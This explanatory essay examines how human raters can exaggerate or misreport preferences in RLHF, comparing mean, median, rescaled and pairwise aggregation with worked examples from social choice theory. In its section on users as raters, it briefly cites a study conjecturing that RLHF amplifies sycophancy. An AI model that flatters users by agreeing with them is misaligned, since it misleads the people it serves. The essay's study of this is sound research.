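# Do Human Raters Exaggerate? Numeric Scores, Pairwise Comparisons and the Training of AI Systems

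## How human judgments become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training AI systems using people's judgments of their output. Raters, called "annotators" or "labelers" in much of the literature, read a language model's responses and judge how good they are. Developers use these judgments to make the model more likely to produce responses like the better ones. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write down the right answer in advance, such as choosing the tone of a condolence note or deciding how much detail an explanation needs.

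A rater can give a response a numeric score, choose the better of two responses, or choose one and say how strongly they prefer it. Developers combine the judgments of many raters, and a rater who knows this can try to gain more influence over the result by exaggerating. Whether that works depends on how developers process the judgments.

### One prompt, two responses

Lambert gives a simple example in *Lecture 2* of his online course on RLHF. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B is a vague statement about light and the atmosphere "and stuff".

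With numeric ratings, raters score each response separately on a fixed scale, such as 5 out of 5 for A and 2 for B. In a pairwise comparison they only pick the better response, A, and in a graded comparison they also say how much better it is. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected ratings and graded comparisons for the same responses. Their raters scored each response on five-point scales for helpfulness and several other qualities. Then they chose among six options running from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with a seventh for pairs in which neither response was valid. Wang and colleagues left out a tie to discourage noncommittal answers. Scales differ between developers. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, of the same course, shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and the eight-point scale,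 without a tie, used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude.

People can't judge every response an AI system will write, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, on the judgments they have. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number that estimates how much people would like the response. The AI system then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the system close to its starting point.

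Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a formula for the ideal result of this training. It multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(β × score), then rescales the results to add up to one. Here exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and β sets how strongly the training favours high-scoring responses. If A scores 1.5 higher than B, the training multiplies the odds of A against B by about 4.5 when β is 1 and by about 90 when β is 3. A modest change in a score, whatever caused it, can therefore cause a large change in behaviour.

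### Two ways to fit the scores

Numeric ratings suit regression. The reward model predicts a score for each response, and training minimizes the squared differences between its predictions and the raters' scores. If three raters give A scores of 5, 5 and 4, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their mean, 4.67. A developer who picks squared error has therefore also chosen to settle disagreements by averaging, perhaps without thinking of it as a choice.

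Comparisons contain no scores, so developers need a formula that connects choices to scores. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(a rater chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

If a = 2 and b = 0.5, then b − a is −1.5, exp(−1.5) is about 0.22, and the chance that a rater chooses A is 1/1.22, or about 82%. Scores of 12 and 10.5 would give the same chance, since only the difference matters. Fitting estimates the scores from the raters' choices. If 75 raters in 100 chose A, the best-fitting value of a − b is about 1.1, and if 95 chose A, it is about 2.9.

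A reward model fitted to comparisons scores some responses well above their rivals and others only slightly above, but the size of the gap depends on how often people picked the winner. The strength of each person's preference affects the gap only indirectly, to the extent that people waver more over close calls. Graded comparisons, in which raters also state how strongly they prefer a response, could supply that information, and some developers use it when fitting the model. But according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces comparisons to "chosen" and "rejected" before training and keeps any ratings separately.

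### When raters disagree

This loses little on the prompt about the blue sky, because nearly everyone prefers A. On other prompts, people can disagree even when they all answer honestly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that an answer one user finds thorough can seem like a wall of text to another. People can also welcome caution in a safety-critical setting but find it irritating in casual conversation.

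Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast. Response A includes a joke about religion and response B does not. Three raters find A slightly livelier, and two find it offensive.

| Rater | Rating of A | Rating of B | Pairwise comparison | Graded comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | A | A slightly better |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | A | A slightly better |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | A | A slightly better |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | B | B much better |
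| 5 | 1 | 5 | B | B much better |
| Combined | mean 2.8 | mean 3.8 | A wins 3–2 | B ahead by 0.6 on average |

The last cell counts "slightly better" as 1 and "much better" as 3. The raters' opinions are the same in every column, yet the ratings and the graded comparisons favour B while the plain vote favours A. This is because the plain vote ignores intensity, meaning how strongly a rater prefers one response to another. Averaging lets two raters with strong preferences outweigh three with weak ones, who would win a plain vote. There is a decent case for either method. A developer who wants to avoid giving serious offence will want to measure intensity, but will have to trust raters to report it accurately.

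Data cleaning can remove strong objections before any model is trained on the ratings. To stop outliers from distorting the result, Wang and colleagues sent each pair to between three and five raters and averaged the three graded answers that were closest together. In the toast example, that procedure would keep the three mild votes for A and discard both strong objections, whether they were sincere or exaggerated. Together with dropping the tasks on which even the closest three answers were far apart, it raised their measure of agreement between raters from 0.49 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement.

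### Exaggeration and its lookalikes

Raters 4 and 5 may have reported their true opinions. But suppose rater 5 found the joke only a little tasteless and would, if candid, have given A a 3 and B a 4. She wrote 1 and 5 because she expected the others to like the joke and wanted to pull A's average down. She was exaggerating, which means deliberately reporting a stronger preference or a more extreme score than one holds in order to move the aggregate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a very similar example of strategic feedback, in which a rater gives a 0 to offset other people's enthusiasm.

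Exaggeration is one form of strategic misreporting, which Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) define in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A rater misreports strategically by answering according to preferences other than their own so that the finished system better serves their real ones. Choosing the response they like less is another form. The paper treats strategic misreporting separately from sabotage, in which an attacker corrupts some share of the data.

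Three habits other than exaggeration can lead a rater to score two responses 1 and 5. One is scale use, a rater's usual way of turning opinions into numbers. Some people favor the ends of any scale and others rarely leave the middle, so of two raters with identical opinions, one may report 1 and 5 and the other 3 and 4. Stanford's *Conclusion* to an online textbook on learning from human preferences mentions this kind of calibration problem as a drawback of ratings, which otherwise carry more information than rankings.

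Carelessness can also distort ratings. A tired rater may skim, miss a qualification and mark down a good answer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions may distort preference data systematically, so that the errors would not cancel out. The paper proposes to test this hypothesis, though fatigue is a familiar problem in repetitive jobs.

A rater may have had no opinion before being asked. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no view on, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. On other questions, people form a view on the spot from whatever catches their attention. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies both findings to AI training. It reports that one rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and someone who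 saw only the 100 could mistake it for enthusiasm.

A single extreme score therefore reveals very little about the rater. Asking the same question twice helps somewhat, since careless and improvised answers tend to change. But people who habitually use the ends of the scale and people who deliberately exaggerate can both answer consistently. Telling them apart requires changing what raters stand to gain. If the same people give extreme scores under a rule that rewards them and moderate scores under a rule that does not, habit is a poor explanation.

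### Who would want to exaggerate

Raters have reason to exaggerate if they care how the finished system behaves, expect others to disagree, and believe that one answer can shift the result. They have less reason if they lose money when their ratings differ from other raters'. Paid raters, ordinary users and consulted members of the public differ sharply in these incentives, so evidence about one group may not apply to another.

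Most preference data for large models has come from paid workers, often hired through crowdwork platforms or contractors. To choose raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained on such data, OpenAI compared candidates' judgments with those of its own researchers and used 75% agreement as a soft cut-off (Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). Coyne calls this role "extension", because raters extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at. Other employers mix in test questions whose answers they already know, and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies how to tie pay to workers' answers on such questions.

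All of this pushes raters towards conformity. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes workers who suppress their own views and guess "what the requester wants" because they fear not being paid. Extreme answers are especially risky when the employer measures agreement as Wang and colleagues did, with a statistic that penalises large gaps much more heavily than small ones. Paid raters also have little reason to expect their ratings to have influence. Google told Engadget (*Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*) that contractors' ratings do not directly affect its algorithms and are used in aggregate to measure how well its systems work.

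Coyne notes that in an early project, Anthropic did not filter raters by agreement and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. A paid rater with strong political views and a lenient employer could try to tilt a model. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of raters who amplify narratives they favour, though as a possibility and not a documented case. Typical paid raters seem to distort the training signal more by playing it safe than by trying to tilt the model.

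Users have no employer to please. They give feedback by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, or by choosing the better of two answers that a product such as ChatGPT shows side by side. They care about the product, but each is one of a great many users, and a thumbs up or down can't show how strongly they feel. A user who wanted more influence would have to vote more often, perhaps from several accounts, a familiar problem in online voting that Conitzer and colleagues raise. If a company tailors a system to one person's feedback, that person has nobody to outvote, so overstating a dislike would only make their own results worse. A more likely problem is that users may sincerely reward answers that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) conjectures that this bias grows when people judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves.

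The motive is strongest among members of the public whom a developer consults on contested values. In the approach known as Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group, chosen to be representative, picks the written principles that a model must follow. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" because its members' judgments count because of whom they represent, whether or not the designers agree. Participants know that others will disagree, since that is why the developer asked them, and they may also know how their answers will be used. Coyne suggests that a developer could ask such a group outright whether the system should be able to produce a given output.

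The safeguards that restrain paid raters do not suit public consultations. Test questions with official answers would again impose the designers' views, and Coyne argues that agreement between participants is the wrong measure for a group meant to represent a divided population. Developers who consult the public therefore lose these checks when participants have the most to gain from overstating their case, and have to rely on the question format and the rule for combining answers.

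## What averaging rewards, and what the median changes

The simplest way to combine numeric ratings is to take their mean. A rater who disagrees with the others can then gain by exaggerating, and a little algebra shows by how much.

### The best report under a mean

Suppose n raters score a response from 0 to 10 and the developer averages the scores. One rater wants the mean to come as close as possible to t, which is also the score she honestly thinks the response deserves. The other raters' scores add up to S. If she reports r, the mean is (r + S)/n. Setting this equal to t and solving for r gives her best report:

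r = nt − S.

If the answer lies off the scale, her best report is the nearer end of the scale.

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with three raters. One thinks a response deserves a 3 and suspects, correctly, that the other two will give it a 6. If all three are honest, the mean is 5. To bring the mean down to 3, she would have to report 3 × 3 − 12 = −3, which is below the scale's minimum, so she reports 0. The mean falls to 4, halfway between the honest result and the 3 she wanted.

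Writing m for the average of the other raters' scores turns the formula into

r = t + (n − 1)(t − m).

She should overshoot her honest score by its distance from the others' average, multiplied by the number of other raters. Reporting her honest score is best only if it equals their average or is already at the end of the scale towards which she would exaggerate. With three raters, she should exaggerate by two points if she disagrees by one. With 101 raters, a disagreement of a tenth of a point is enough for her to exaggerate by ten points, the whole length of the scale. In a large group, she can guess whether the mean will be above or below her ideal and report the opposite end of the scale, without knowing S.

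One rater's influence on the mean shrinks as the group grows. Among 100 raters, one score can move the mean on a ten-point scale by at most 0.1, so someone who finds lying even mildly unpleasant may not bother to exaggerate. But AI developers often collect only a handful of ratings per response. With five raters and a scale from 1 to 5, one person can move the mean by up to 0.8. If the reward model reproduced that mean, and training used the formula from Halpern and colleagues with β at 3, a shift of 0.8 would multiply the odds of the response by about 11.

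In a small group, however, the most extreme score isn't always a rater's best choice. In the wedding toast example, rater 5 thought response A deserved a 3, and the other four scores added up to 13. If she wanted A's mean to be 3, her best score was 5 × 3 − 13 = 2. She gave it a 1, which lowered the mean to 2.8, below what she wanted.

### When everyone exaggerates

The other raters can exaggerate too. In the three-rater example, once the first rater reports 0, the two who want a 6 can each report 9, which raises the mean to 6. The first rater is now worse off than if everyone had been honest, but going back to her honest 3 would raise the mean to 7, which is even further from what she wants. The scores 0, 9 and 9 form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own report.

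Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, work out this equilibrium for groups of any size, on a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone whose ideal is above the final mean reports 1, and everyone whose ideal is below it reports 0. Only people whose ideal exactly matches the outcome might report something in between. In a large group where everyone's score counts equally, the final mean y satisfies

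y = 1 − F(y),

where F(y) is the share of people whose ideal is y or lower. In other words, the mean settles at the point where it equals the share of people who want it to be higher.

Even when everyone reports either 0 or 1, the mean usually isn't extreme. As it rises, more people find it too high and switch to 0, which pushes it back down. If people's ideal values are spread evenly over the scale, the mean settles at 0.5, the same as if everyone had reported honestly.

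The final mean can differ from the honest mean, but only within limits. If the final mean is y, then a share y of the group has ideals of at least y, so the honest mean must be at least y × y. An honest mean of 0.5 therefore rules out any final mean above about 0.71, and the mirror-image argument rules out anything below 0.29. The distortion in that case is at most 0.21. Renault and Trannoy prove bounds that allow slightly more distortion when the honest mean is off-centre, up to 0.25 when it is 0.25 or 0.75. On a scale from 1 to 7, that is a substantial error of 1.5 points, though much smaller than the individual exaggerations that cause it.

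When opinion is lopsided, exaggeration tends to distort the average more in one direction than the other. If most people want a value near 0, they have little room to exaggerate downwards, while anyone who wants a higher value can use most of the scale. With an honest mean of 0.1, exaggeration can push the result as high as 0.32. So when nearly all raters condemn a response, its few defenders have more room to exaggerate than its critics.

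The way French firms pay a training tax offers some evidence that people report extremes. Firms must pay the tax but may choose which schools and training programmes receive it, so the overall split is an average of the firms' choices, weighted by what each pays. According to Renault and Trannoy, firms typically give everything to one institution, even though they could divide it. This fits the theory, but firms might also do it to avoid paperwork. Laboratory experiments with mean and median rules test the theory more directly.

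Even when the final mean is moderate, the individual scores have lost most of their meaning. A 1 now shows only that a rater wanted a higher result, not how strongly they wanted it. This hurts people with intense views the most, because they were already near the end of the scale and have no room left to exaggerate.

In the wedding toast example, three raters honestly gave A a 4 and B a 3, while two gave A a 1 and B a 5. Averaging these honest scores puts B ahead, 3.8 to 2.8. Now suppose each rater wants each response's mean to match their own honest score, and all five exaggerate as far as that helps them. The three who like A raise its score to 5, and the two who hate it are already at 1, so its mean rises to 3.4. The same three lower their scores for B to about 1.7 to offset the two 5s, which brings its mean down to 3. The developer chose averaging over a plain vote so that strong objections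 would count, but exaggeration by the raters with mild opinions makes A win anyway.

Elections show a similar pattern. *Overstating* (Nuñez and Laslier, 2010) studies elections in which voters give points to candidates and the highest total wins.

When the electorate is large, strategic voters overstate their preferences, and a finer scale doesn't change the equilibrium results, so a scale from 0 to 10 works just like one with only 0 and 1. More generally, *Preference Intensity Representation* shows that two such rules are equivalent in large elections if their most extreme ballots are the same apart from the units. Neither result holds for small electorates, where a moderate score can be the best one, as it was for rater 5.

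### Why the median removes the motive

If the developer takes the median in the three-rater example, the result is 6 whether the first rater reports 3 or 0, so exaggerating doesn't help her, and neither would any other false report.

The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that this holds beyond the example. The median is strategyproof, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting, whenever people have single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked when each person has an ideal value and, of any two values on the same side of it, prefers the nearer one.

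To prove this, suppose the number of raters is odd, and let m be the median when one particular rater is honest. If m is her ideal, she has nothing to gain by changing her score. If m is above her ideal, her honest score is below the median. Changing it to any other score up to m leaves the median unchanged, and changing it to a score above m either leaves the median unchanged or raises it further from her ideal. If m is below her ideal, the same argument works in reverse. The argument holds whether or not the other raters are honest, so she doesn't have to guess what they will do.

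With an even number of raters, statistical software usually takes the midpoint of the two middle scores, which again lets a rater gain by exaggerating. If two raters honestly report 4 and 6, the midpoint is 5, and the first can get the 4 she wants by reporting 2. Always taking the lower of the two middle scores restores the guarantee that no rater gains by exaggerating.

Moulin also found a family of strategyproof rules that add fixed, made-up scores, known as phantom votes, to the real ones before taking the median. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, single out the version with phantom votes spaced evenly along the scale. It is the only strategyproof rule that is also proportional, meaning that when every score is at one end of the scale or the other, the result is the same as the mean.

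Suppose three raters give a response 10 and two give it 0. The plain median is 10, and it would be the same whatever scores the two low raters gave. If we add four evenly spaced phantom scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, the median of all nine numbers is 6, the same as the mean of the five real scores.

With equal weights, Renault and Trannoy's formula for the equilibrium of the averaging contest is exactly the median with evenly spaced phantoms. A developer who uses this median gets the same result that fully strategic raters would reach by exaggerating against a mean, but the raters can report what they think. If the developer expects heavy exaggeration anyway, this median seems clearly better than the mean, because it gives the same result and keeps the individual scores usable.

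Developers can also move from means to medians when they fit a model, by minimizing absolute errors instead of squared ones. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, compared a family of error measures for learning how a scientific community weighs criteria like novelty and technical quality. Only the sum of absolute errors met their three requirements: the method had to follow unanimous reviewers, never put a paper below one with worse recommendations, and be strategyproof.

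The proof assumes that every reviewer reads every paper and that reviewers agree on the scores for each criterion. Each rater of AI responses sees only a small fraction of the data, and a reward model uses ratings of one response to predict scores for others. Switching to absolute error would limit the influence of extreme scores, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that raters would then do best by scoring honestly.

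### What the median discards

The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far a score lies from the middle, but this means it also discards the distances that raters report sincerely. In the wedding toast example, A wins with a median of 4 to B's 3. The two raters who found the joke offensive could have given A a 3 instead of a 1 without changing the result. Adding evenly spaced phantom scores lowers A's median to 3.4, which still beats B's 3.

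Renault and Trannoy trace the difference to two ideas of how opinions can cancel out. Under the mean, if one person's ideal rises by two points and another's falls by two points, the result stays the same. Under the median, two new people with opposite extreme views cancel out, wherever the result is. Both ideas sound fair, but no rule that respects unanimous opinion can satisfy both. A developer who wants strong objections to count for more has a reason to prefer the mean, though it also gives raters an incentive to exaggerate.

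The mean also depends more than the median on how the scale is numbered. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, point out that averaging makes sense only if the scale is not too arbitrary. If raters choose between "poor", "fair" and "excellent", a developer could code these as 1, 2 and 3 or as 1, 2 and 10, and the choice could change which response has the higher mean. The median needs only the order of the labels, so some of the intensity it discards may have come from the developer's coding rather than from the raters.

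### Raters who care which response wins

Moulin's theorem covers a rater who wants a response's score to be close to her honest rating. Many raters may instead want the AI system to give one response and not the other. Such a rater wants the response she favours to score as high as possible and the other as low as possible, whatever she thinks they deserve.

The median no longer protects against manipulation in that case. Suppose three raters score two responses from 0 to 10:

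| Rater | Honest score for A | Honest score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Median | 6 | 5 |

A wins, and two of the three raters prefer it. But if rater 3 lowers her score for A from 7 to 0, A's median drops to 4 and B wins. Her honest 7 was above A's median, so moving it below the median changed the result. She didn't need an extreme score, since a 4 would have had the same effect.

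Voting theorists have argued about this for years. In score voting, also called range voting, the candidate with the highest mean score wins. In majority judgment, the candidate with the highest median grade wins. *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?* (Darlington, 2018) tested both in a simulated election with 999 voters spread along a political spectrum. Candidate A stood at the centre and candidate B slightly to one side, and voters gave higher ratings to candidates closer to them. A was the favourite of 551 voters and B of 448. Darlington then had B's supporters, beginning with the most extreme, give B the highest rating and A the lowest. The winner changed after 9 voters did this under score voting and after 14 did under majority judgment.

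Darlington, who argues for a rival voting system, calls this the overturning of a landslide. It was a landslide by head count, but his setup puts the candidates' honest median ratings only about 0.02 points apart, so a few voters could easily close the gap. A's supporters also stayed honest throughout. The simulation shows that the median can be nearly as fragile as the mean in a close contest, but it doesn't establish how often ratings will be that close.

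Darlington also explains why honest voters could feel cheated by majority judgment. A voter who rates both candidates above their medians, or both below, could swap the two ratings without affecting the result. In another of his simulations, with voters and candidates placed at random, about 40% of voters were in this position on average. Campaigners could truthfully tell them that their preference would count only if they exaggerated it.

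In *Judge*, Balinski and Laraki, who devised majority judgment, dispute the assumption that people care only about who wins. They consider it plainly false for judges in competitions, who care about the grades and the full ranking. They also think it is false for many voters, since people express opinions by voting for minor candidates who have no chance of winning.

In AI training, how well the median protects against exaggeration probably depends on what the developer asks. Suppose members of the public choose how cautious a system should be with medical questions, from 0 to 10. Someone who wants a 6 will usually prefer a 7 to a 9, so single-peaked preferences are a reasonable assumption and the median works well. But when raters score competing responses, training responds to the gap between the scores, so a rater who cares about the system's behaviour will want to make that gap as wide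 as possible. The median would give much weaker protection there, even on the same scale.

### Several scores at once

Developers often ask raters for several scores, such as helpfulness, accuracy and tone. They can take the median of each score separately. This remains strategyproof if each rater has a single-peaked preference about each score and judges it independently of the rest.

Another option is the geometric median, which treats each rater's set of scores as a point in space and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. Engineers like it because a minority of bad data can't move it arbitrarily far, whereas a single rater who can report any number can move an average anywhere. When each rater gives only one score, it is the same as the ordinary median.

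The geometric median is not strategyproof when each participant reports two or more scores. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023), in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, explain this by picturing each participant pulling the result towards their reported point with the same force, however far away that point is. With one score, a participant can pull only left or right along a line, and an honest report already pulls towards the score they want. With two scores, they can pull in any direction on a plane, and pulling straight towards their preferred point isn't always most effective, because the other participants' pulls change direction as the result moves.

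Their simplest example has three participants, one of them extremely far to the right. The three equal pulls balance only when they are 120 degrees apart, which confines the result to a line, whatever the strategic participant reports. If she reports her ideal honestly, the result isn't the point on that line closest to her ideal. By reporting a different location, she can move the result to the closest point, which cuts its distance from her ideal by about 13%.

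El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that no fixed limit on the gain from false reports holds in every situation. For a large group whose honest opinions follow a reasonably smooth pattern, they find a limit that depends on that pattern. Large gains also require the strategic participant's ideal to lie in a very particular place, so they expect strong incentives to be rare in practice. Their main worry is polarization. The best false reports move closer to the dimension on which people already disagree most, and if everyone did this, the other dimensions would gradually stop mattering. This could easily happen in a public consultation on one heated question and several dull ones.

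Dietrich and List, who give the most general recent statement of the problem, prove that a rule nobody can manipulate must settle each issue using only the judgments on that issue, and must not change the result when someone switches to agreeing with that result. The mean fails the second condition. If half the group says 10 and half says 20, the mean is 15, but it moves when one person changes from 10 to 15. The median meets both conditions but has problems when the issues are connected.

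Suppose a response's overall score must equal its accuracy score plus its tone score.

| Rater | Accuracy | Tone | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 6 |

The two medians don't add up to the median overall score, even though each rater's two scores add up to that rater's overall score. The developer could discard the overall column and add the two medians, for a total of 4. But then rater 1, who thinks the response deserves a 6 overall, can report a 4 for tone instead of her honest 1. This raises the median for tone to 4 and the total to 6.

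Dietrich and List prove that when three or more issues constrain one another in this way, any rule can be manipulated if it always gives consistent results, accepts any consistent judgments, treats participants equally and doesn't favour one position over another when the group splits between two. They add that people won't necessarily manipulate such a rule, because they need to know something about the others' judgments to do so and may care about being truthful.

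### Rescaling each rater's scores

A developer who wants to keep the mean might try to remove exaggeration before averaging. A common adjustment subtracts each rater's average from her scores and divides the results by her standard deviation, a measure of how spread out her scores are. This corrects well for differences in how raters use the scale. If one rater scores three responses 1, 3 and 5 and another scores them 2, 3 and 4, their adjusted scores are identical.

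Rescaling also makes it useless to exaggerate every score equally. If a rater doubles the distance of every score from her average, dividing by her standard deviation cancels the change. She can still exaggerate some scores more than others, but the squares of her rescaled scores always add up to the number of responses she rated, so she can give one response more influence only by giving others less.

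Rescaling each rater's scores to the same average and spread makes honest scoring the best strategy for some goals. Suppose a rater benefits from every point a response gains, in proportion to how much she likes that response. Under a plain mean, she would give each response either the highest or the lowest score. After rescaling, she does best when her scores are proportional to her true opinions, because among all sets of scores with the same average and spread, the one that matches her preferences most closely gives her the largest total benefit.

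A rater who cares about one close contest has a different best strategy. Suppose her honest scores for responses A, B and C are 5, 4 and 1, and she knows that C has no chance of winning. After rescaling, A leads B by 0.59. If she reports 5, 1 and 3 instead, the lead grows to 2.45, but she has to rank C above B, although she thinks C is much worse. Under a plain mean, she could have given A the largest possible lead without placing C above B. Rescaling therefore leads her to report a false ranking instead of just exaggerating, which is arguably worse for training.

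Rescaling can even increase a rater's influence over particular responses. Suppose she rates 100 responses on a five-point scale, gives 98 of them a 3, and gives a 5 and a 1 to the two she cares about. After rescaling, those two scores are about seven standard deviations from her average. The original scale limited how far she could push any one response's score, and rescaling removed that limit. A developer could restore a limit by capping the rescaled scores, though the cap would also affect raters who sincerely found two responses exceptional.

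Rescaling each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem either. It sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, but a strategic rater can still give every other response a 0 or a 1.

Rescaling has another drawback when raters see only a few responses. Each of the five raters in the wedding toast example scored only two toasts. If the developer rescales each rater's two scores on their own, the preferred toast always gets +1 and the other −1, whether the rater gave them 4 and 3 or 5 and 1. A then wins by three raters to two, as in a pairwise comparison.

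## What pairwise comparisons remove, and what they leave

Raters can't exaggerate in a pairwise comparison because it has no scale. Suppose instead that five raters score two responses, A and B. Four prefer B by 1 point and the fifth prefers A by 2, so A is 0.4 points behind on average. A system that chooses between them using the Bradley–Terry model's logistic formula picks A about 40% of the time. If the fifth rater claims to prefer A by 6 points, A moves 0.4 points ahead and the system picks it about 60% of the time.

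Suppose instead that each rater makes a single pairwise comparison. A gets one vote in five whether the fifth rater's gap is 2 or 6, so the fitted model picks A 20% of the time. She could change that only by voting for B, which would make the result worse for her. With two responses and one vote each, voting honestly is every rater's best strategy, whatever the others do. Unlike the median's guarantee, this guarantee also covers raters who care only about which response wins.

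### When the strong preference is sincere

The fifth rater may really prefer A by 6 points. If a point means the same to everyone, she gains 6 points when A is chosen and the other four raters lose 4 in total, so A is better for the group. But the votes haven't changed, so the fitted model still picks A only 20% of the time, which is worse for the group than choosing at random. Pairwise comparisons prevent exaggeration only by not recording how strong any preference is.

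*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a case with the same structure. A company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. When the company asks whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, most prefer other content, so the assistant learns to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need the grant to afford college.

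Siththaranjan and colleagues note that regression on honest numeric scores would take into account the strength of raters' preferences, though both groups would then have a reason to exaggerate.

Collecting more votes doesn't solve the problem. A larger sample measures the share of people who prefer A more precisely, but that share is one in five whether the minority's gap is 2 or 6. Halpern and colleagues explain that the problem also arises when people don't always pick their favourite. Unless the chance of choosing a response rises linearly with the strength of the preference, two populations can produce identical vote shares and still differ in which response benefits them more.

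### Consistency can pass for intensity

Comparisons carry some information about how strongly raters prefer one option if raters choose less consistently when the options are close, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. In the model, someone who prefers A to B by 1 point picks A 73% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 2 points picks it 88% of the time. Raters can distort this information by choosing more consistently than the model predicts.

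| How the five raters choose | Share of choices for A |
|---|---|
| All follow the Bradley–Terry formula | 39.1% |
| The fifth rater always picks A | 41.5% |
| One of the other four always picks B | 33.8% |
| All five always pick the response they prefer | 20% |

If the fifth rater truly preferred A by 6 points and followed the formula, A's share would also be 41.5%, so we can't distinguish her in the data from a rater with a milder preference who always makes the same choice.

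Raters with mild preferences gain the most from always picking the option they prefer. Under the formula, a rater who prefers B by a single point would still pick A about a quarter of the time. By always picking B instead, any one of the four such raters can move the result more than twice as far as the fifth rater can. If everyone always picks their preferred option, the result is a plain vote and the information about intensity is lost.

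Whether this counts as misreporting is debatable. Kleine Buening and colleagues call raters truthful if their answers follow the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for their real preferences. By that definition, someone who slightly prefers A and picks it every time is misreporting, even though she always names the response she prefers. The researchers chose this definition to separate manipulation from the correction of random errors. If raters could revise their answers after the random draw, some revisions would only fix mistakes.

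It doesn't seem dishonest, in the ordinary sense, for a rater to pick A every time when she only slightly prefers it to B. Developers ask raters to choose the better response, and don't tell them to vary their answers when the choice is close. If a rater sometimes picks B because she misread it, then picking A every time just means she is paying attention. The fitted model will overstate how strongly she prefers A, but that error comes from the model's formula.

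It's different if her answers vary because the responses do. Suppose she slightly prefers short responses but sometimes finds a longer one better overall. If she always picks the shorter one to push the system towards brevity, some of her answers are false, which is misreporting on any definition.

Inconsistent answers are just as hard to interpret. A rater who picks A half the time may have a weak preference or no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent answers in two datasets leaned systematically in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Such a filter may remove many answers that reflect no real opinion, but it will keep raters who exaggerate consistently.

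### With three responses, false rankings can pay

A reward model has to score many responses, and with more than two options, voting honestly is no longer always a voter's best strategy. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by the share of raters who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all its rivals.

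The proof starts from the fact that when the model fits the data as well as it can, the average win rate it predicts for each response equals the observed one. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against every rival, so a response with a higher average win rate must also have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo, whose work preceded Bradley and Terry's. The result assumes plenty of data, an even mix of pairs and a separate score for every response, conditions that real reward models only approximate.

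The Borda count brings back a crude measure of intensity. A rater who ranks one response first and another last separates them by more points than a rater who ranks them next to each other. Raters can therefore exaggerate a preference by ranking other responses between the two.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last, and three rank blue first, red second and green last. Each colour gets 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, so red has 7 points, blue 6 and green 2. Red wins, even though three of the five people like blue best and blue would win if green were not an option.

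Maura-Rivero and colleagues treat these rankings as sincere and object that the result overrides the majority. But the same rankings could come from a lie. Suppose all five people really think green is the worst.

| What people report | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 7 | 8 | 0 |
| Both red supporters put blue last | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| The three blue supporters also put red last | 4 | 6 | 5 |

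If everyone is honest, blue wins. The two red supporters can make red win by choosing green over blue whenever they see that pair. In a fitted Bradley–Terry model, their lie turns a lead of about 0.4 for blue into a lead of about 0.3 for red. If the blue supporters retaliate, blue wins again, but green finishes ahead of red even though everyone thinks green is the worst.

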